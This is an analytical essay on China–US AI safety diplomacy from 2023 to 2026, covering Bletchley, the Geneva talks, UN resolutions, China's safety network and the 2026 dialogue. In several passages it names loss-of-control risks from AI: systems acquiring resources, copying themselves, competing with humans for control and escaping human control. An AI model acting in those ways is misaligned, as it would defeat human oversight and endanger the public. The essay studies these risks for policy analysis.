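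Both documents call for international cooperation and for AI that serves people, but they differ on the main problem. At Bletchley the governments concentrated on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, and warned of "serious, even catastrophic" harm, either deliberate or accidental. They were particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks. The Initiative mentions unpredictable risks and the fate of humanity, but does not explain how a frontier model might cause a catastrophe. It gives more space to sovereignty, discrimination, monopolies and supply chains, on which the Bletchley signatories said little or nothing.

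China's signature is weak evidence that its leaders shared the fears in the Declaration. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, observes that the Declaration placed no new requirements on anyone, and that Chinese officials had often worried about being cut out of international governance. By signing, China kept its place in those discussions. On the second day of the summit, a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with leading AI companies to test new models before release.

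### Does a right of access answer a fear of catastrophe?

The obvious objection to the equal-rights argument is that it addresses who may build AI, whereas the fear at Bletchley was about what people might build. Distributing chips fairly, so that every country had an equal chance to train models, would not stop a model from helping a terrorist make a pathogen. Wider access could even increase the risk, because more laboratories would be working with dangerous systems and any one of them could make a fatal mistake.

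A defender of the Chinese position could answer that limits on a technology need the consent of the countries they bind, and that no country will consent to permanent inferiority. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a precedent for accepting limits in return for access. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology, which helped make the limit acceptable.

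But that right came with conditions, including international inspection, and the Initiative attaches no comparable condition to the right to develop AI. Such conditions would also be harder to write for AI. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026), Biden's former security adviser, notes that a fairly clear line separates nuclear power from nuclear weapons, while the same AI model can both advance science and cause great harm. Inspectors can count missiles but would struggle to discover everything an algorithm can do.

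Ending American chip controls would help China far more than most of the countries it speaks for, because China already has the companies and engineers to use the chips. Countries without large AI industries need training, electricity and affordable computing more urgently than the chips to build a frontier model. This explains why American officials interpret China's calls for equality as a request to lift sanctions, though it does not make the principle wrong.

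The reply therefore succeeds on catastrophic risk. The equal-rights argument is stronger as a condition for cooperation. China has good reason to reject a safety regime that would lock in the American lead, and to ask for something in exchange for accepting limits. But the argument doesn't justify refusing to test its own models or withholding a warning about a dangerous accident.

### The Geneva talks

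At their meeting near San Francisco in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI. The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) gives the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account of the talks, including who attended.

Yang Tao, head of the ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. He brought officials from the science and industry ministries, the NDRC, the CAC and the Party's foreign affairs office. Two technology officials led the American side: Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council. The Commerce Department, which also sent representatives, was responsible for both America's new AI Safety Institute and the chip controls, which interested China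 more.

Each side explained how it saw the risks of AI and what it was doing about them. China asked for the UN to be the main channel for global AI governance and protested against American "restrictions and suppression" of its AI industry. The White House said its delegation had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. Neither government announced an agreement, and American officials had told reporters beforehand not to expect one.

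American participants were nevertheless dissatisfied. They had come to discuss the technical risks of advanced models, and complained afterwards that the Chinese side relied on diplomats who knew more about relations with America than about AI and kept returning to export controls. The choice of Yang as leader fits this complaint. In Beijing's view, however, the chip controls were part of the subject. If dependence on foreign chips is itself a threat to *anquan*, it is one of the main risks that a meeting on AI risk should cover.

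The Chinese side described the meeting more warmly and blamed Washington for the lack of progress. The Foreign Ministry called the exchanges deep, professional and constructive. Lü Xiang, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told Global Times that China still hoped to cooperate but that American hardliners were not going to change. Earlier that month, Reuters had reported that the Biden administration was considering restricting China's access to the most advanced American AI models, on top of its existing limits on chips. This gave the Chinese delegates a new grievance about the same models the Americans wanted to discuss.

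Sullivan takes a middle view, writing that the Geneva talks produced no significant results but that the two sides identified critical areas of risk that needed more work. They did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

### Two resolutions at the United Nations

The United States and China found it easier to support each other's proposals at the UN General Assembly. On 21 March 2024 the Assembly adopted, without a vote, a US-drafted resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. More than 120 countries sponsored it, including China. On 1 July the Assembly adopted, also without a vote, a Chinese resolution on helping countries build their AI capabilities, which more than 140 countries sponsored, including the United States.

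The American resolution put more weight on human rights and on safeguards throughout an AI system's life. China's focused on training, infrastructure and technical help for developing countries, and called for an open and non-discriminatory business environment, a phrase that Beijing could also apply to trade in chips. But the American resolution, on safe AI systems, also covered the digital divide between rich and poor countries, and China had accepted it. Each government could tolerate the other's priorities in a non-binding document. Neither resolution covered military uses of AI or set limits on frontier models.

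China sponsored the American resolution when it could simply have let it pass, which suggests that it does not oppose every safety text from Washington. But China gave up nothing by sponsoring the resolution, and the UN was the forum it preferred.

### The Party decision of July 2024

The Party also gave AI safety a higher priority at home that month. Its Central Committee adopted a decision on economic and social reform on 18 July 2024 and published it three days later, according to CGTN's *Resolution of CPC Central Committee on further deepening reform comprehensively* (2024). The decision contains about 300 reforms that officials are to complete by 2029. One is to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", in the official English version quoted in Bit Wise's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*.

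The Chinese word here is again *anquan*, but its place in the document helps narrow the meaning. The Central Committee dealt with generative AI and public opinion in a different section. The call for oversight is in a passage on public safety, after food, medicines, disaster relief and biological risks, and directly after cybersecurity. Sheehan concludes that the Party had large-scale threats to the public in mind, not the political content of chatbots. Such concern was new at this level. Sheehan told Alex Colville, in an interview published by China Media Project, that two years earlier people in China's AI world had sometimes raised these worries in private, but the worries were not part of mainstream policy debate.

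Official explanations soon made the meaning less clear. One mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, but not loss of control. An article in People's Daily was closer to the concerns of Western researchers and called for "frontier safety technology" and ways to keep large models controllable. On 12 August Zhuang Rongwen, the head of the CAC, set out his agency's plans, starting with Chinese models and computing power, then applications, and finally safety, where he promised standards for testing and emergency response. The dangers he named, as AI Safety in China reported, were leaks of personal information, fake information and breaches of intellectual property, which are unlike epidemics or floods.

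The first concrete result came in September, when the standards committee TC260 published its AI Safety Governance Framework. It covers the possibility of AI acquiring resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control. It also lists other states' "malicious" blocking of the global AI supply chain as a risk of AI. China Media Project describes the framework as closer to a road map or wish list than a law. The Chinese concept of AI safety is broad enough that a negotiator who accepted this list of risks as the agenda for safety talks would have agreed to discuss American chip controls.

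The July decision is still the best evidence from these two years that the Party's top leaders were concerned about AI accidents. China had a foreign audience to please at Bletchley, but not in a domestic reform plan. However, the plan also lists AI among the strategic industries that the state should promote, and it sets no deadline for AI oversight other than its general deadline of 2029.

### November 2024: a statement in Lima and a network in San Francisco

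On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Sullivan calls this the two leaders' first substantive joint statement on the national-security risks of AI.

Hardly anyone believes that a machine should decide to launch nuclear weapons, yet the sentence took more than a year to negotiate. Sullivan says this was because Chinese officials are sceptical of any American proposal to reduce risk, and because Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so agreeing with Washington would mean departing somewhat from Moscow's position. He worked for the president who secured the agreement, so he has an interest in presenting it as an achievement. His 2022 call for the largest possible technological lead may also help explain Chinese officials' scepticism.

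The two governments did not agree to any inspections, and neither had to give up a weapon it was known to want. But the statement went further than Bletchley, because it ruled out a particular use of AI and China made it jointly with its main rival. China would not have agreed to it if it rejected safety cooperation with Americans on principle. The statement also shows how slowly trust accumulates, if the two governments needed a year of diplomacy to make a promise that required so little of them.

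Four days later, officials from AI safety institutes and similar bodies met in San Francisco to launch an international network. Its members were the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the European Union. China was not a member. The members planned to share methods of testing models, and British, American and Singaporean experts had already tried out a joint test on a Meta model.

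One possible explanation is that China had no institute to send. Its government had said nothing officially about creating one, and several agencies were competing to lead on AI governance. But this cannot be the whole reason, because Australia was a founding member and did not announce its own institute until a year later. Most members were American allies or close partners, and they had practical reasons for caution, since tests of a frontier model can reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit.

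For Beijing, the network was an example of the exclusive groups that the Initiative had condemned. The exclusion was not complete, since Andrew Yao and another leading Chinese scientist, Ya-Qin Zhang, advised the international scientific report on AI safety that Britain had commissioned after Bletchley. China had also passed up some chances to cooperate. It attended the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 but did not sign the ministers' statement, which proposed work on thresholds for severe risks. By the end of 2024 other countries had shut China out of joint testing, though Americans could reply that China had not yet offered to share any testing of its own.

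## 2025: AI for economic growth, and a safety network beside it

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. R1 came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model in mathematics and programming, and anyone could download it for free. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day, because investors were no longer sure how many chips AI would need. DeepSeek had trained the model on which R1 was built using chips that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the American controls of October 2022.

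In the following weeks Premier Li Qiang and Xi both met DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). Officials now had an example of a Chinese laboratory that could compete with the world's best despite the chip controls, but they still worried about falling behind. Liang had said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the Politburo's AI session that April, Paul Triolo wrote that Chinese leaders probably still saw a lag in AI as an existential threat. R1 seems to have made officials more confident in the plan they already had. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, observed in the same forum that DeepSeek's success had not changed the government's strategy. The government still expected companies to make the breakthroughs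 while it improved their access to computing power and data.

In 2025 Chinese leaders spoke more gravely about AI risk but postponed their most ambitious AI law. This only partly fits the Carnegie Endowment's suggestion that they tighten control when they feel technologically strong, which implies that new restrictions should have followed R1.

### The Politburo session

Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University known for his work on computer vision, lectured to the Politburo on 25 April. According to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi then told the members to face the gaps in China's AI and to win superiority in it. He listed tools the state could use, including taxes, government procurement and AI lessons at every stage of schooling.

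Xi also said that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges", and asked for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI noted in the DigiChina forum that Chinese leaders had never called AI risks unprecedented, and that documents at this level rarely devote a whole paragraph to safety. But Xi did not describe a particular danger. Helen Toner of Georgetown University found no mention of generative AI, large language models or artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the official account. An emergency system could be meant for a model that escapes human control or for a wave of deepfakes.

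Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment expected regulation to follow soon. He also thought that Xi had taken the phrase "public good" from a statement that Chinese and Western scientists issued in Venice in 2024, which would show that their ideas had reached China's leadership. However, the scientists had called AI *safety* a global public good, meaning that every country benefits when one makes its models safer. Xi used the phrase for AI itself, which is mainly an argument for sharing the technology with poorer countries, as he went on to recommend.

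### The AI law

About three weeks after Xi asked for faster work on AI laws, the State Council published a 2025 legislative plan that left out the draft AI law. In 2023 and 2024 it had listed the draft among the bills to prepare for the legislature. In the 2025 plan it promised only to "advance legislation for the sound development of AI", in the translation by Geopolitechs (2025).

Zhang Linghan, one of the scholars who had argued for softer chatbot rules in 2023, denied that the government had lost interest. She pointed out that other bills, such as the Stamp Tax Law, had disappeared from annual plans and passed later. She thought AI needed separate laws on data, algorithms and particular uses, as well as a general one. Her examples don't explain why the AI bill disappeared just after Xi had asked for speed. The government may have preferred ministry rules, which it can change quickly,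 to a law that would fix companies' duties for years.

Some legislators wanted more. Quan Heng, a Shanghai deputy to the National People's Congress, proposed a law that would ban some uses of AI and regulate others according to their risk, much as the European Union does. The law would also fund research and help recruit talent. Geopolitechs did not expect China to adopt anything like the European law, but did not think China was abandoning regulation. In June 2025 Shanghai's internet regulator opened investigations into three AI services that had gone back online without permission or adequate safeguards.

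The delay also mattered in Washington, where some American companies cited China's lack of a national AI law as a reason not to regulate them strictly. Chinese companies can make the same argument about America, so light regulation in either country becomes a reason for light regulation in the other.

The legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. The article combines support for research and computing infrastructure with stronger ethical standards and risk monitoring, according to China Services Info's *China approves amendment to Cybersecurity Law highlighting safe AI development*. In May 2026 the State Council confirmed for the first time that it was preparing a "comprehensive" law, as Phoebe Zhang reported in *What do China's plans for 'comprehensive' new AI law mean*. On 3 November 2026 NDRC official Wang Ruomeng promised faster progress, but Caixin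 noted that China still had no national AI law.

Wang's remarks suggest what the law might contain. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn*, a Vietnamese report, says he wanted safety standards to cover models from development to use, and developers to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Applying the standards during development would narrow the exemption laboratories have had since 2023. He also promised companies transition periods and room to experiment.

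### AI Plus and the question of AGI

On 26 August 2025 the State Council published its "AI Plus" plan, which directs officials to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its targets are for smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030, and for China to have a fully "intelligent" economy and society by 2035. The 2017 plan set goals for China's world ranking and the size of its AI industry, whereas the new targets measure how widely people use AI. None of them sets a capability level for China's best model.

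Late in 2026 an industry ministry official said that more than 30% of China's larger manufacturers had adopted AI, according to Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). That figure is a poor guide to whether China will meet the 70% target, because the two measure different things. By then the core AI industry had passed 1 trillion yuan, the 2017 plan's target for 2030.

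Many specialists conclude that Chinese policymakers want useful applications more than AGI. Kyle Chan made this case to a committee of the US Congress in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026). He said China's position is partly a matter of necessity, because export controls limit its laboratories' computing power and its laboratories have much less money than American ones. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. But Beijing also sees its best chances in manufacturing and robotics, where China already has the factories and suppliers. Loke thinks Beijing believes it can win the competition with America through AI adoption.

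Others are less sure. Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute argued in the DigiChina forum that officials tacitly support AGI, as long as it is economically useful and has basic safety mechanisms. Triolo took Xi's remarks as a bid for supremacy. DeepSeek and Alibaba also talk about achieving AGI. Both accounts may be right, because a government can leave pursuing AGI to companies and focus on adoption itself.

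The focus on applications makes the risks of frontier models look less urgent. If AI is a tool for factories and hospitals, its dangers are lost jobs, wrong diagnoses and leaked data, which appear where people use it and can be handled by the responsible ministry. China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 repeatedly raises AI's effect on employment, as the newsletter AI Safety in China noted in *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*. Someone who expects AGI also worries about the model itself, perhaps before anyone outside the laboratory has used it. An official with adoption targets has little reason to think about that danger first. Even the CAC's chief engineer, Wu Dong, said in November 2025 that China would continue to prioritise AI development until 2030, according to *Governance, tech key to healthy AI* (Li, 2025).

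But backing AI for economic growth doesn't make the models safer. Chan judged in April 2026 that China's best models were several months or more behind America's, so a dangerous ability that appeared in an American model could appear in a Chinese one fairly soon afterwards. Wide adoption would also make failures more damaging. If AI agents reached 90% of users, a fault in one popular model could disrupt many industries at once.

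A country that wanted only AI applications would lose little from an international limit on the largest training runs, and its rivals would have to stop first. If Chinese officials oppose such a limit, they probably either want to keep the chance of reaching the frontier or distrust whoever would write the rules. Xi's call for superiority suggests that wanting to reach the frontier is at least part of the reason.

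### A network instead of an institute

Chinese scientists who worried about frontier models gained an official platform on 11 February 2025, when the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) held its launch at the AI Action Summit in Paris. Its eight members include two universities, Tsinghua and Peking, and four research centres: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. The other two, the China Center for Information Industry Development and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, belong to the industry ministry.

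Britain's AI Safety Institute, which it later renamed the AI Security Institute, shows how little CnAISDA had of its own:

| | CnAISDA | British institute |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Coalition of existing institutions | New government body |
| Budget | None of its own, as far as known | £50 million a year |
| Staff | No dedicated staff, as far as known | More than 100 |
| Model testing | Left to individual members | Tests models itself |
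| Main work | Represents China abroad and advises the government | Testing, research and work with other countries |

CnAISDA named ten experts but no director, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), and listed Tsinghua's address as its own. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that an NDRC official publicly confirmed the government's backing, but CnAISDA's exact relationship with the state remained unclear. It has no known power to make a company submit a model for testing or delay a release.

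Fu Ying, the former vice minister who announced the network, was asked in Paris why China had not set up an institute. She replied that many ministries, research bodies and companies already worked on AI safety, and that a network let all of them take part and share what they knew (*As long as U.S. and China can cooperate and work together*, 2025).

Singer and colleagues add a political explanation, which is that a coalition spared the government from choosing among the groups that had competed during 2024 to become China's safety institute. Beijing and Shanghai had each acquired an institute, and websites had appeared for purported national bodies. The coalition also imposed no new requirements on developers. Canada, France and India had built their institutes out of existing organisations too, so this structure alone does not show that China lacked commitment. The coalition's lack of a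 budget and staff is better evidence of weak commitment.

The membership reflects the same balance. The information industry centre does little work on AI but coordinates industry bodies, including the semiconductor association, and promotes technology shared between civilian and military users. Singer and colleagues suspect it may be there to represent development interests. In March 2025 the US government put the Beijing Academy on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations it names. The listing gave American researchers another reason to avoid the academy, though it did not forbid all contact.

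The word order in CnAISDA's name also depends on the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. The document it presented in Paris differs in a similar way. The English version calls for scientists and governments to set "early warning thresholds" for systems that could threaten humanity's survival. The Chinese version calls only for early warnings about such systems, which would not require anyone to agree in advance on how much risk is too much.

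Even so, the document went further than the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. It proposed agreement on red lines and ways to stop people from distributing and running dangerous models. It also gave national safety institutes an important role beside the United Nations, although Beijing had usually preferred to work through the UN alone. In July 2026 the network gathered more than 70 Chinese and foreign participants in Shanghai to discuss testing and standards, according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue* (2026) from Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. In its first year and a half, the network's international work had consisted mainly of talks, which require less of participants than other forms of cooperation.

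### The case for taking catastrophe seriously

The network has modest powers, but the best-known people around it hold strong views on the dangers of AI. At the World AI Conference in 2024, Andrew Yao compared advanced AI to a new species many times more powerful than humans. He said it would eliminate humans if they did nothing, either because of the nature of the machines or through the actions of malicious people. By July 2026 he was dividing the risks into misuse, "long-horizon" loss of control and cognitive erosion.

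Zeng Yi, a professor at the Institute of Automation, told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that nobody had given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect humans. Two months earlier he had signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Xue Lan and Yao co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* that warned of large-scale misuse and an irreversible loss of human control. Xue also led the drafting of a Chinese paper on AI safety as a global public good. If AI safety is a public good, each government is tempted to do too little and let the others pay for it.

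Fu's argument is more political. She told Henry Kissinger in 2019 that people could keep AI under control if China and the United States worked together, but that the machines were "more likely to gain the upper hand" if countries used AI against each other. She repeated this in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (2025), which describes three levels of concern: the risks of today's applications, the risks of future AI, and geopolitical interference. She blamed the third on American efforts to block China's progress.

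Fu's argument is a good reason for Washington to keep talking to Beijing, but it applies to China too. If rivalry makes AI harder to control, China should warn the United States about a dangerous accident even while the chip controls remain. But Fu linked cooperation to respect for each country's "core interests", which gives Beijing grounds to withhold it whenever relations are bad.

She also disagreed with Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian scientist who led the international report on AI safety, about open-source models. Fu said that openness helps people find and fix weaknesses, and that the secrecy of some large companies worried her more. Bengio accepted the first point but feared that bad actors would misuse open models. His fear is hard to reconcile with the network's proposal to stop the distribution of dangerous models, because a developer cannot recall a model that people have already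 downloaded.

These warnings show that concern about catastrophe does not come only from the United States, but they are weaker evidence of what the Chinese state believes. Singer and colleagues think the experts' concern is genuine, but that the government backed CnAISDA mostly to gain a place in international discussions.

### Who defines the risk

Dong Ting's *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (September 2025) explains such warnings differently. She writes that governments normally identify a danger and then decide how to control it. Nuclear weapons have a measurable blast and fallout, but nobody can prove to everyone whether the greatest risk of AI is unemployment, discrimination or a machine takeover. Governments and companies can therefore start with the rules that suit them and describe the risk to match. Whoever gets their preferred definition accepted as "scientific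 consensus", she argues, gains power over markets and technology.

She gives the example of American talk of existential risk from frontier models, which presents Silicon Valley as both the source of the danger and an essential partner in controlling it. Europe emphasises ethics and trustworthy AI, where it can build on its experience of regulating data. China's description of AI safety as a global public good challenges Western dominance. Companies, too, choose safety tests that favour their own methods.

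Dong's argument explains a good deal, including why TC260 listed foreign interference with supply chains as an AI risk. To her credit, she also applies it to China. But a warning can be true even if someone benefits from it. Researchers can test whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen, whoever paid for the test, just as scientists can measure the temperature even though oil companies and solar panel makers have an interest in what people believe about the climate. Yao and Zeng also don't fit her argument well, because they repeat the supposedly American warning even though it does nothing for Chinese companies.

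Dong accepts that real safeguards remain essential. Her argument justifies giving China a say in which risks an international body studies and asking who gains from each definition, but it would not justify ignoring a particular test result.

Her remedy is more doubtful. She thinks a single global framework is neither achievable nor necessary, and prefers "competitive governance laboratories" in which countries try different rules and learn from each other. That works well for labelling deepfakes, where a country can correct a bad rule. But if one country's rules allowed an AI system to escape human control, the others might not have time to learn from the mistake.

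### Is AI like nuclear technology?

Many proposals for international control of AI draw on nuclear precedents, including Guterres's idea of an AI agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai, who teach at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, argue in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (2025) that comparing AI to nuclear technology is a trap.

Su and Jia first compare how nuclear technology and AI spread. Nuclear technology came from secret, tightly controlled laboratories and has a limited range of uses, while AI develops largely through open research and shared code, and becomes valuable as people find new uses for it. Nuclear regulators know what the danger is, even if they may not know where it is. With AI, nobody can reliably predict what the danger will be, which Su and Jia call "common ignorance". They think central control suits nuclear technology, but that AI needs many overlapping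 rules and institutions.

Su and Jia think people make two mistaken comparisons. The first treats AI as similar to nuclear technology because each stands out from the other technologies of its time. This pushes AI towards secrecy and military control, and may draw money away from later technologies. The second likens China's relationship with the United States to the Soviet Union's, although the Chinese and American economies depend on each other and many other countries matter. Su and Jia say American hawks encourage this comparison to win support for a harder line on China. Talk of a non-proliferation treaty for AI could also start a race, as countries hurried to advance before the rules shut them out.

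Their main example is the Biden administration's "diffusion" rule of January 2025, which sorted countries into groups and denied advanced chips and model weights to China. They argue that DeepSeek showed this approach would fail, because its open model was available to everyone. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025.

The critique is strongest on finished models, which people can copy far more easily than plutonium. It is weaker on training frontier models, which takes thousands of scarce chips in large data centres. Su and Jia acknowledge that large language models turned computing power into a bottleneck, but they don't consider that governments could therefore monitor it. Chan thinks export controls will not stop China in the long run, but finds that they have slowed it.

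"Common ignorance" can also support the opposite conclusion, because developers have more reason to test a new model before release if nobody knows what it may do. Su and Jia recommend learning to live with uncertainty and warn against policy driven by fear, but their own list of better comparisons includes food safety, where governments inspect factories and order recalls.

Besides inspections and non-proliferation treaties, the nuclear age produced agreements that required neither trust nor control over uranium. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, and in 1971 they promised to notify each other of nuclear accidents that could lead to war. Su and Jia's argument therefore counts against a single powerful AI agency modelled on the nuclear one and against dividing the world into two blocs, but not against incident alerts or shared testing.

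### The Action Plan and a new organisation

Li Qiang presented China's Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the Trump administration published a plan about winning the AI race. Most of the Chinese plan's thirteen points cover matters such as infrastructure, data, open-source development and help for poorer countries. Its proposed safety measures include testing, controls that vary with the level of risk, shared information about threats, and emergency response. The plan is more practical than the 2023 Initiative, but it still binds no government and sets no limit on frontier models.

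Li also announced that China supported the creation of WAICO, provisionally based in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become exclusive to a few countries and companies. Later that year, in New York, he announced an initiative to spread the use of AI abroad. AI Frontiers took this as a sign that China put development ahead of safety in its diplomacy as well as at home.

WAICO started work in July 2026 with 29 founding countries, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026). CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* describes WAICO as vague and argues that it mostly gave an institutional form to China's existing projects with individual developing countries.

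The proposal shows that China was willing to build international institutions when it could help write the terms. It shows much less about whether China would accept limits, because WAICO treats governance mainly as giving more countries access to AI. Dong's argument applies here too, because this definition makes a lack of AI the central risk, one that China is among the countries best placed to remedy. A government can join WAICO for the training courses without deciding whether frontier models might escape human control.

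## January to May 2026: talks resume and Chinese experts state their objections

At the start of 2026, China and the United States had held no official talks on AI risk since meeting in Geneva in May 2024. Some Chinese experts wanted to resume them. In January Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called at Davos for the two governments to revive the dialogue, and in February Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter AI Safety in China. The Trump administration showed little interest until April, when it changed its mind because of a new American model.

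### Why Mythos mattered

On 7 April the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, because it was so good at finding flaws in software and writing attacks that exploit them. CFR's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* recounts that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training could ask it in the evening for a way into a remote computer and have a working attack by morning. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a version to dozens of organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so they could repair their own systems first.

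No Chinese company took part. In ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, analysts at the research firm IDC point out that Chinese banks, hospitals and energy companies use much of the open-source software in which Mythos had found flaws. These organisations could install fixes once they were public, but Glasswing members would learn of the flaws sooner. At a closed meeting in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access to Mythos, and the company refused. The request alarmed White House officials, according to TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which summarises a New York Times report.

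Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* gives several reasons why Washington wanted talks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought Chinese models might be only six to twelve months behind Mythos. If American companies had to test such models before release, Chinese companies would gain ground during the delay. If only the United States restricted access to these models, criminals and terrorists could get equivalent ones from China. White House officials told Laurie Chen of Reuters that systems like Mythos made a channel of communication with China essential.

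Mythos changed American policy more than expert opinion in China. Tsinghua CISS, the security studies centre in Beijing, had published *Misuse of Advanced AI by Non-State Actors* (2026) two weeks before Anthropic's announcement. But Mythos gave Chinese critics a new example of exclusion. In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (2026), Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a leading foreign policy think tank, called Glasswing an exclusive AI club.

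### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, and he and Xi agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI. Neither government published an agenda or a date.

Both governments were slow to announce even this much. The Chinese account of the leaders' talks, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), covers Taiwan, trade and Ukraine but not AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year in farm sales, but also omits AI. These omissions don't mean that AI was unimportant to them. The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) found that China had also left out rare earths and the White House had left out Taiwan, two of the most sensitive issues between them.

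On 19 May, a reporter from the state broadcaster CCTV asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about AI. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed that the leaders had agreed to the dialogue and said they had held "constructive exchanges", according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026* (2026). The White House had still made no formal announcement, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, but Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had discussed the subject in interviews.

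The two sides described the purpose of the talks differently. Guo said that China and the United States should promote the development of AI and improve its governance. Bessent told CNBC (2026) that they would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminal gangs. He said the Chinese were willing to talk because America was ahead, and that Washington would put "U.S. values" into its best practices and "roll those out to the world". Trump was less sure that the talks would achieve much. He told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails, but that agreeing on them was hard while the two countries were competing.

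In *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), three Fudan University researchers interpreted Bessent's remarks. They thought both countries could accept a focus on non-state actors, because it drew attention away from what the two governments might do to each other. But they took his remark about American values as a sign that Washington wanted to write the rules for everyone.

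Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks. On 3 September, Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua CISS, still called the gap of more than two years remarkable in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026).

### Chips, timing and broken promises

Geopolitechs, whose author takes part in unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts, gives the fullest list of Chinese doubts about joint safety work. Most of the people it cites are unnamed, but other Chinese scholars have made several of the same points in public.

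The biggest doubt, shared by many Chinese analysts, is whether a country trying to slow down China's AI industry wants to cooperate for the sake of safety. The Fudan researchers call chips the easiest test of sincerity to verify. Shortly before the summit, the White House had accused mainly Chinese groups of large-scale distillation (training their models on the answers of American ones), and a congressional committee had advanced a bill to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. The Communist Party's main journal complained of a "systematic ecosystem blockade".

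American policy on chips was less uniform than this suggests. Washington had reportedly allowed about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 each of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not its best. None had reached China, which CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* attributes to the Communist Party's restrictions on purchases. The Fudan researchers say the American terms were part of the problem. The US government would take a share of the revenue, and the chips had to pass through the United States for testing, raising fears of tampering. China had a plausible security reason to refuse the chips, but its refusal makes it hard to judge from these sales whether the United States was sincere.

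Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, rejects any exchange of chips for safety commitments. He argues that the two governments can discuss extreme risks without such a bargain because a misused model could cause a catastrophe in either country, wherever its developer was based. This is a good argument for discussing accident warnings or testing methods, which would benefit China even if it distrusted the United States, but it is weaker when China would have to accept a limit on its own models and rely on America to do the same.

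Some Chinese observers also think Washington seeks negotiations and guardrails when its technological lead is small, and relies on pressure when its lead is large. The timing in 2026 fits this view. By March the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences, although the gap was wider on expert tasks. Bessent, however, said that talks were possible because of America's lead.

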